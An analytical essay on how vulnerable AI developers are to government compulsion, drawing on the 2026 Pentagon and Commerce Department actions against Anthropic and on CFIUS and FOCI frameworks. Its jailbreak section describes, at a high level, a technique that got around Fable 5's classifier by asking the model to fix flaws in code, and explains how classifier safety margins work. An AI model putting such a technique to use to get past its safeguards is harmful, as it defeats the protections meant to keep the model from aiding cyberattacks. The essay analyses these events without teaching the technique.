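# Assessing how vulnerable an AI developer is to compulsion by governments

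## What it means to compel an AI developer

An AI developer, or lab, is a company, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, that trains the most capable AI models and serves them to customers. A government compels a developer when it makes the developer do something it would rather not do, by legal order or by a credible threat of loss. The pressure can come from the home government, where the developer has its headquarters, or from any foreign government with some hold over its staff, servers, customers or suppliers. How far the pressure can go depends on what the developer has and who else has a copy.

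### What a developer controls, and how a model reaches its users

An AI developer's central asset is a very large file containing its model's weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the weights as the billions of numbers that make up the model and that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy. The developer also runs a service, using computers that take a customer's request over the internet, feed it through the model and send back the answer. A person may use the service through an app, while a company's software connects through an application programming interface (API). Neither route gives the customer access to the weights.

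Which requests a model fulfills also depends on terms of use, filters and safety training. Terms of use are a contract about what customers may ask for. Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers. In safety training, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it declines certain requests. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, uses an invented scenario to show why these layers matter. The Pentagon obtains Anthropic's model Claude under a contract without the usual restrictions, but Claude still refuses work that looks like part of an automated kill chain, because the refusals are in the weights. A new contract can remove a term of use, and an engineer can switch off a filter in an afternoon, but removing trained refusals takes more training by people who have the skills and may not want to do it.

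Most customers of the leading American models use a service that the developer runs itself. The developer can cut off any of these customers, and a government that wants the weights knows which company to approach. Many businesses reach the same models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which runs them in its own data centres. This adds another company that a government can pressure, and often another country, since the cloud companies have data centres in many countries.

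A model can also run on the customer's own machines. Some developers install closed models on isolated hardware for governments and large firms, but the usual case is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) discusses Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, with the weights due for release within two weeks. The developer cannot control copies that customers have already downloaded, so an order to disable or change the model would affect the developer's own service and future versions, while existing copies would keep running.

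### The three demands

Governments can ask a developer to alter a model or its terms of use, to hand over weights or data, or to disable a service.

The clearest example of a demand to alter comes from February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic was holding out for two exceptions, which it named as mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On its face, the dispute was about terms of use. A demand to retrain Claude without its refusals would have been different and harder to enforce. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* mainly argues that the legal answer depends on which of these the government wants.

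A demand to hand something over could be a court order that tells a developer to copy its weights onto a government server, or to deliver one customer's stored conversations. A developer can only hand over what it has kept. With its model Fable 5, for example, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data so that it could study attempts to get around the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Those 30 days of data would also be available to an investigator.

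That statement announced an actual case of disabling. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. An assessment should judge the order by its effect, which was to disable a service worldwide, even though its wording restricted only some users.

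The demands also differ in how easily a government can hide them and whether they can be undone. Customers notice a shutdown at once, and it can be reversed. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), citing the company's prospectus, reported that the restrictions were later lifted and the models came back. A quietly altered model may look the same to its users. A transfer of weights can't be undone, and the public may never learn of it. A single overall grade for "vulnerability" would hide these differences.

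### Regulation, persuasion and theft

Compulsion overlaps with ordinary regulation, which also makes companies do things they would rather not. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes "approval regulation", in which a developer would need a government's clearance before it trained a model, released the weights or opened an API. Rules of that kind apply to all developers, predate any dispute, and give the losing party a way to contest the decision. Compulsion in the narrower sense is a government demanding a particular act from one company at a time the government chooses. The two are hard to separate when officials can apply a general law to a single firm. For example, the US Commerce Department can regulate through an "is informed" letter, which also compels the company that receives it by immediately imposing an export licence requirement.

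Persuasion is a request that the developer can decline without consequences, but officials seldom say in advance what the consequences of refusing will be. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, whose account Rozenshtein reports, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable 5 or withdraw it, and used export controls only after the company refused. Another developer might have expected this and complied with the first request, leaving no order for anyone to find. A count of known orders will therefore understate how often governments get what they want.

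Encryption, guarded buildings and staff vetting help protect a developer's weights from thieves, who take them without asking anyone at the company. These measures do little against a government order, because the people who receive it hold the keys, so a well-secured developer can still be quite easy to compel.

### Who needs the assessment

A government that buys a model for serious work wants to know whether someone else could change it afterwards. The United States has long asked defence contractors with foreign owners a version of this question, under the heading of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). With AI, the buyer may also worry about the supplier. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the February dispute. In a court brief defending the label, it cited the opacity and speed of model development and a breakdown of trust, according to Whitford (2026),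 in *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation*. The government most worried about others tampering with a model is often also among those best placed to order changes to it.

Allied states fear losing access to AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the two models without warning or any remedy under their contracts. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, so few states can build a substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic hardware, and keeping open-weight models in reserve.

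One of the cited tests gives some idea of how much capability an ally would lose by falling back on its reserve of open-weight models. British and American government evaluators tested models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break through. The open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The test covers only cyberattack. The evaluators had also turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the results compare raw ability rather than the service an ally would have bought. Still, an ally that falls back on open weights gives up a good deal, and if the best open model is Chinese, it also replaces one foreign dependence with another.

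Business customers care about whether service continues and who bears the loss if it doesn't. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and customers to consider whether they need controls that establish the nationality of AI users (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

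Investors care about how compulsion would affect the value of their shares. According to the prospectus, the events of 2026 may cause material losses of revenue, and similar actions could recur. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) considers the extreme case, in which the government takes the whole company. The US Constitution lets the government seize private property, including shares, if it pays just compensation. In Porcaro's simplest example, the government pays $200 million to gain control of a company with 100 million shares trading at $2. He suggests that the government might get Anthropic for far less than the $1.4 trillion at which the company hoped to list. If compensation follows the market price, shareholders have as much reason to fear the pressure that comes before a seizure as the seizure itself, because that pressure can lower the price.

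The developer has the most to learn from an assessment, because it can still move servers, redraft contracts or change what data it keeps before any demand arrives. It also has the strongest motive to overrate its ability to resist. A promise to customers that it would refuse means little until someone outside the company has checked what would happen after a refusal.

### Should a developer be able to resist?

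Low vulnerability to compulsion may not always be desirable, because there are reasons to want governments to have some power over developers. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), published by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, two days before the June order, compares frontier models to aircraft. It proposes that independent testers examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that hastens the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei would limit this power to those four dangers and wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

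The best argument for such a power is that the people a dangerous model would hurt never agreed to the risk, and a company competing for customers is a poor judge of its own product. Mark and Scher add that governments have tended to act only after a disaster, as the United States did when it created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. If an AI system acts against its makers' intentions, there may be no chance to respond afterwards. On this view, a developer that nobody can stop is a hazard even if its intentions are good.

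Opponents reply that governments will use a power to stop models beyond the limits its advocates set. The June order strongly supports their case. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic obeyed, repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process, and said that this was not one. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but calls the letter "standardless" and wants Congress to write a proper framework. That seems the right lesson, and it supports a better statute more than it supports immunity for developers, since by Sacks's account the company kept a dangerous product on sale after a warning. The two sides still disagree about how dangerous it was. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) anticipated another complaint, that Anthropic wants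 strict rules in order to lock in its own lead. Even if that is true, governments would still need the power, though it is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the tests.

There are also orders that no government should give. Amodei describes an automated drone army that obeys unlawful commands trained soldiers might refuse, and a surveillance system that works out the most private details of every citizen's life. If machines take over such work, a model's trained refusals may be the only check left in place of a soldier's refusal, and a government that can order a developer to remove them can remove that check without repealing any law. Anthropic has made a narrower case to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the Pentagon's label in September. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling leaves American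 companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

But nobody elected Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and a supplier that overrules lawful decisions of an elected government is exercising public power without answering to the public. Amodei partly agrees. He mentions the East India Company and doubts that AI can safely be left wholly to companies or wholly to governments. Anthropic's position can be defended on the grounds that refusing to sell falls well short of a veto, because the government can buy from someone else, but this holds only while a comparable rival is willing to sell.

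jhallard offers a practical reason for restraint, which is that coercion may ruin what it seizes. In the scenario the lab does strip out the refusals, but takes twice as long as usual, senior researchers leave, investors take fright, and the government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind. This is a thought experiment by someone who knows the workplace, and one part of it already looks too pessimistic. Public confrontation with Washington was supposed to be enough, along with a few departures, to start the slide in valuation. Nine months after the first threat Anthropic was seeking $1.4 trillion. Whether a lab would survive a forced retraining is still anyone's guess.

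Much of the disagreement is easier to resolve when each kind of demand is considered separately. A person can want governments to be able to disable a model but not to have its refusals removed in secret, which is roughly Amodei's position. Most structural safeguards, meaning arrangements of ownership, law, location or technology that should make compulsion fail whoever is in charge, can't make such distinctions. Publishing a model's weights prevents a vindictive shutdown, but also the recall of a model that helps people make pathogens. Requiring a court to approve each order works better because a judge can examine the reasons, but it protects the developer only as far as the government obeys judges.

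An assessment of vulnerability therefore examines which governments could force a developer to meet which demands, how quickly they could do it, and who would notice. It does not judge whether the demands are justified. If an assessment finds that the US government could shut off a model in an evening, a US official may be reassured and a British official alarmed, even if both interpret the finding correctly.

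## Two attempts by the United States government in 2026

The US government tried to compel Anthropic twice in 2026. The company refused the Pentagon's demand in February and obeyed the Commerce Department's order in June. The first case is thoroughly documented because both sides had to present their evidence to judges. Most of the public record of the second comes from Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

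American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The terms of use were looser than the commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

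That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on another Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. Amodei defended these in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, writing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

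Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and said that other vendors had never raised them. He then said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and from other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable, and this later counted against the government in court. They make more sense as bargaining, because a company that can do without the Pentagon's business may be willing to accept exclusion but can't ignore an order to keep supplying.

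Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lawfare observed that by then the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

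Agencies began blocking Claude that same day, but Hegseth did not sign the formal determination until 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael had sent Amodei revised contract language with the message "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon was still negotiating after it had imposed the penalty for refusing the contract, so the label looks at least partly like a way to get Anthropic to sign.

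### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon based the label on two statutes. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, concerns adversaries who might sabotage national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines risk more broadly. Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) can hear challenges to the 2018 Act, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

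In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 label on 26 March. In Washington, three judges declined on 8 April to suspend the label imposed under the 2018 law, but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

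In her final ruling, on 27 August, Lin gave Anthropic nearly everything it had asked for. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. By August the government had backed away from most of this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining reason was a lack of trust, which Michael had tied in the memo to Anthropic's statements in the press. Lin also pointed out that officials were meanwhile discussing joint work on Anthropic's Mythos model, which would be unusual if they suspected the company of sabotage.

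The Pentagon also had some reasons for distrust unrelated to the press. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had once told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. A commander could reasonably dislike having to call a supplier for permission. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before the label that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

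Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" at the hearing in Washington on 19 May. Anthropic's lawyer answered that a department that distrusts a model can simply stop buying it.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the label on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the majority opinion, which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote and Judge Neomi Rao joined. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic had argued that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had it. The majority replied that the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would shape in training. The Pentagon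 had also skipped the advance notice the law normally requires, but the majority considered any error harmless because Anthropic had later made its objections and lost.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, not an openly stated contract restriction. She added that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

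The conflict between the courts comes partly from differences between the statutes, and the majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts did disagree on free speech, where both considered the same events. Lin concluded that the government acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while the majority concluded that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

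Each view has good evidence. On 24 February Hegseth made the label depend on the contract term alone, which supports the majority. But the two restrictions had been in force for about two years without complaint, and the Pentagon could have avoided them by changing suppliers. It did not need to bar its contractors from all business with Anthropic, and that part of the response looks much more like punishment.

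The majority's account should worry other developers more than Lin's does. If the government was punishing the refusal itself, any supplier that refuses is exposed, and a federal appeals court has held that such punishment is lawful. Under Lin's account, in which the government was punishing speech, a company could have avoided punishment by refusing more quietly.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". This is a sound reason to reject the contract terms, but a weaker one for treating the company as a security threat.

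On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also objects that the Pentagon justified skipping notice with a single sentence about urgency, and that it received less procedural protection than foreign organisations accused of terrorism. The court had not acted on the petition by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the label stays in force while the petition is pending.

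### What the refusal cost

Before Lin suspended the measures, defence contractors had begun looking for ways to drop Claude. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model, although that agency is not part of the military. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company told the court that the measures, if they stood in full, would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. By September it said the label had already cost it billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

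These are estimates by a company that was suing for relief, and Lin's injunction stopped the broadest measures within a month. The loss of customers with no connection to the Pentagon is still informative, because they were reacting to the risk that the government would target them too. A court order can't fully remove that fear.

Anthropic kept its two restrictions on the use of Claude, but they no longer bind the Pentagon, which had objected to them. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal could not keep the Pentagon from pursuing the two restricted uses with another company's model. A government can therefore fail to compel one developer and still get much of what it wanted from another.

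### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The ban took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Rozenshtein writes that the government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

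The ban on foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone because online services have very little information about their customers' citizenship. A billing address or an internet connection gives some idea of where a person is, but the order covered a French engineer working in Ohio as well as one in Lyon. The order included no grace period for building a nationality check. Only Anthropic's older models kept running.

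With more notice, Anthropic might have kept some American customers connected. The first users to return, on 26 June, were US organisations that the government had approved for Mythos 5, and organisations are easier to vet than anonymous individuals. The ability to sort users by nationality would limit the damage to a developer from an order like this one, but it would also make it much easier for a government to demand that the developer cut off a single country.

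### How serious was the jailbreak?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said on the day of the order that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It described the flaws the model found as minor and already known.

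Eighteen days later, Anthropic gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It said the model had identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, had written code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

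Anthropic explains that some of its filters are classifiers, which are smaller AI systems. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than ever before. A minor jailbreak only gets requests within this margin past the classifier, so the user gains little. A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic considers the Amazon technique minor, and it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when the order ended.

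The comparison with other models is good evidence about what the Amazon researchers obtained, but it doesn't show how much more a determined attacker might have obtained by building on the same trick. A cautious official would want to know that, because Anthropic itself says the model behind the filters finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

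Still, the evidence favours Anthropic on the narrower question of this jailbreak. Sacks's account, as Rozenshtein relays it, describes the danger but gives no test results. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards in place before and after the order and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If so, the center disagreed with another part of its own department, which had judged the protections inadequate.

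Some observers suspected that the June order was a continuation of the February dispute. Hegseth encouraged this suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But he did not send the letter, and the government had a specific report from a company with a financial interest in Anthropic's success. Real alarm, combined with little goodwill, would adequately explain the events.

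### What it took to restore the models

Mythos 5 partially returned on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic, working with the government, had trained to block the Amazon technique. The classifier blocks it in more than 99 per cent of cases, although Anthropic did not consider the technique dangerous. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which makes Fable 5 slightly worse for everyday programming. When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

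On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also published four commitments to the government:

- Before it releases a model that advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government evaluators expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and show them its reports on threats before publication.
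- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of these commitments extend nearly two years of earlier cooperation, and Anthropic does not describe any of them as a condition for getting its models back. But the timing makes it hard to believe that they played no part. They also last longer than the order did. A government that tests each major model before release has a regular opportunity to ask for changes before customers know what they might be missing.

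Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each technique on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. If officials and the company had shared such a scale in June, they could at least have argued about the same criteria. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first, given what the weaker models could do. The scale would restrain the government only if the government agreed to use it.

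If Sacks is right that officials had first asked for a fix or a withdrawal, the order got them both, because Anthropic withdrew the model for almost three weeks and then changed the safeguards. A government that can easily shut off a developer's service can therefore also use that power to get the product changed.

It is uncertain how much the June episode shows about Anthropic's willingness to yield, because the government was pushing in a direction that the company broadly favoured. Anthropic wants its models to resist misuse, so a stricter filter was somewhat inconvenient but did not violate its principles. In February, by contrast, the government had demanded that it loosen restrictions it regarded as essential. Anthropic might have held out much longer in June if the condition for restoring Fable 5 had been permission for mass surveillance.

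### The two cases compared

| | Pentagon, February | Commerce Department, June |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Accept "all lawful uses" of Claude | Cut off foreign nationals from two models |
| Speed | Three days' notice, after months of talks | No notice; both models off within hours |
| Legal review | Two courts, with conflicting rulings after six and seven months | No ruling before the order ended |
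| Cost to Anthropic | Government and defence business; billions of dollars, by its own account | Its two newest models for almost three weeks |
| Outcome | Restrictions kept; one label still in force | New classifier and four commitments |

The outcomes differed largely because the government needed different things from Anthropic. In February it needed a signature that only the company could give, so officials could only penalize refusal. In June it needed Anthropic to stop doing something, and it had a legal order that took effect immediately. Complying took an evening, and refusing would have meant defying export controls.

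Courts helped only in the slower case. Lin's first injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a federal court, but the June episode lasted only 18 days from the letter to the lifting of the controls. Even if Anthropic had sued at once and won just as quickly, the controls would have ended only a day or two earlier. A developer whose main product is offline has a strong reason to settle before a judge can rule. In those weeks, it can rely only on safeguards it arranged beforehand and on the government's own reluctance to keep the product off the market.

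That reluctance existed in June. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry, so both sides wanted it to end quickly. The Pentagon felt less of this pressure in February because it had other vendors. Anthropic's importance to its customers may therefore have shortened the shutdown, but did not prevent it.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, much as Anthropic had already chosen to do with Mythos 5. Such a request is milder on its face than a blacklisting or an export order, but developers have good reason to take it seriously. They have seen Anthropic lose its best models overnight after it had, according to Sacks, declined a request. If a developer agrees, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it was persuaded or feared the consequences of refusing.

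## Setting up the assessment

The United States already has two ways of judging whether someone's influence over a company could endanger national security. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American businesses and offers a way of breaking a risk into parts. The rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which apply to companies that handle classified work, offer a list of facts to collect. An assessor has to adapt both, because they deal only with foreign pressure and don't mention model weights.

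### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

CFIUS needs credible evidence of a risk before it can suspend a deal, attach conditions to it or refer it to the president. It must also assess threat, vulnerability and consequence, as defined in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-based analysis* (2020). The threat is "a function of the intent and capability of a foreign person" to impair national security. Vulnerability is the extent to which the nature of the American business exposes national security to such harm. The consequences are the effects on national security that could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited that vulnerability.

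Suppose a foreign firm wants to buy the only American maker of a valve for submarines. The threat depends on whether the buyer, or a government behind it, would want to withhold the valves and could do so. The vulnerability is that the company is the sole supplier, and the consequence is that submarines are stuck in port. If the navy has a ten-year supply of valves in a warehouse, the consequence is much smaller, no matter how hostile the buyer is.

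For an AI developer, the threat is a government's intent and capability to compel it. The vulnerability is whatever makes the pressure work, such as a service that one company can switch off centrally. The consequences include the effects of refusing as well as complying. For example, Anthropic lost business in February because it refused.

In July 2026 CFIUS published a matrix that sorts common risks into eight categories, some of which closely fit the three demands. "Product integrity" covers a foreign person who might modify or degrade a product, which resembles a demand to alter a model. "Technology transfer" fits a demand for weights, and the categories for personal data and sensitive information fit a demand for customers' conversations. "Supply assurance" covers limits on the supply of a product, which fits a demand to disable a service. The matrix is only illustrative, but an assessor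 can copy its separate columns for threat, vulnerability and consequence.

The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found this three-part division suitable in principle. In practice the parts affect one another. An official who knows that a developer can shut off a model in an evening has more reason to demand a shutdown, so the vulnerability increases the threat. An assessor who estimates each part separately will miss this effect.

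### The questions for defence contractors

Under section 117.11 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an American company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting the company's management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. This applies whether the foreign interest is using that power now or could only use it later.

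Officials weigh eight factors together. Two are about the company's own conduct, namely any penalties for transferring technology without permission and its record of obeying American laws and contracts. The others are:

- the record of espionage against American targets
- the sensitivity of the information the company would see
- the source, nature and extent of the foreign hold, including whether it is a majority or minority stake
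- security agreements between the countries
- any ownership or control by a foreign government
- anything else that shows a foreign interest could influence the company.

The FOCI test depends on power, whereas CFIUS also considers intent. In July 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were still on good terms, an assessor who relied on intent would have rated the threat as low. Hegseth issued his ultimatum seven months later, although the government's legal powers had barely changed. Intent is useful for predicting the next few weeks, but over several years it is safer to assume that someone will eventually want to use a power that exists.

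Contractors report the underlying facts on Standard Form 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). It has nine yes-or-no questions, and every "yes" needs supporting documents. The right-hand column below contains a version of each question for an AI developer, to be answered separately for each government.

| | Standard Form 328 | Version for an AI developer |
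|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do foreign persons own 5 per cent or more of any class of shares? | Does the government, or an investor it can direct, own 5 per cent or more? |
| 2 | Does the company own 10 per cent or more of any foreign business? | Does the developer have a subsidiary or joint venture in the country? |
| 3 | Are any directors or managers foreign? | Which directors and managers are citizens or residents of the country? |
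| 4 | Could a foreign person choose directors or control decisions, even if it never has? | Could the government choose directors, veto decisions or withhold a licence? |
| 5 | Are there contracts, understandings or side letters with foreign persons? | What has the developer agreed with the government, in writing or otherwise? |
| 6 | Does the company have debts or obligations to foreign persons? | Does the developer owe anything to the government, or to a lender it can direct? |
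| 7 | Does 5 per cent of revenue or net income come from one foreign person, or 15 per cent from all of them together? | How much revenue does the government provide, and how much more could it cut off? |
| 8 | Do any managers also work for or represent foreign persons? | Do any managers also work for or advise the government? |
| 9 | Could a foreign person influence the company in any other harmful way? | What else could the government threaten? |

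The thresholds are fairly low. The 2025 revision lowered the threshold for total foreign revenue from 30 to 15 per cent, according to Holland & Knight's *Are We All Clear* (2025). The February 2026 revision kept the same nine questions and thresholds, as Jones reports in *FOCI and the SF-328*.

A "yes" doesn't disqualify a company. Officials then decide whether it is under FOCI, how serious the risk is, and whether a mitigation agreement would reduce the risk enough. This agreement is a contract that limits what the foreign owner may control or see. Officials can revisit their decision when conditions change, for example if the company gets a new owner or takes on new debt.

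The form is also spreading beyond classified work. According to Debevoise's *DoD Proposes New DFARS Rule Expanding Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Reviews* (2026), a rule the Pentagon proposed in May 2026 would require disclosure from contractors with unclassified contracts above $5 million, and would not always exempt commercial contracts. Private companies can use the questions too, as the satellite company Viasat does with its own suppliers in *FOCI Criteria PR000305*. A bank or hospital choosing an AI model could do the same, but without the government's advantage that lying on the official form is a crime.

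### Adapting the questions to AI

The largest change is to replace "foreign person" with "any government", including the developer's own. A developer with no foreign shareholders, directors or debts could answer "no" to almost every question on the official form and still receive an order like the one Anthropic received in June.

Question 7 needs a new threshold as well as new wording. The threshold should be based on how much revenue would be at risk if the government turned hostile, even though that is harder to estimate than what the government pays. Anthropic estimated its losses from the Pentagon dispute at many times the value of its Pentagon agreement, because the government's measures also affected contractors and frightened other customers. A threshold based on payments would have missed most of the government's leverage.

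The form also has no questions about who holds the weights. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain dangerous AI, notes that developers train frontier models using many copies of the weights on different hardware and save numerous intermediate versions, called checkpoints. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An assessor should therefore ask for every place that holds a full copy or a useful checkpoint, including cloud companies' data centres, and who could copy the weights from each place. An assessor should not rely much on a developer's assurance that it has deleted its copy in a particular country, because nobody has yet found a way to verify that weights have been deleted.

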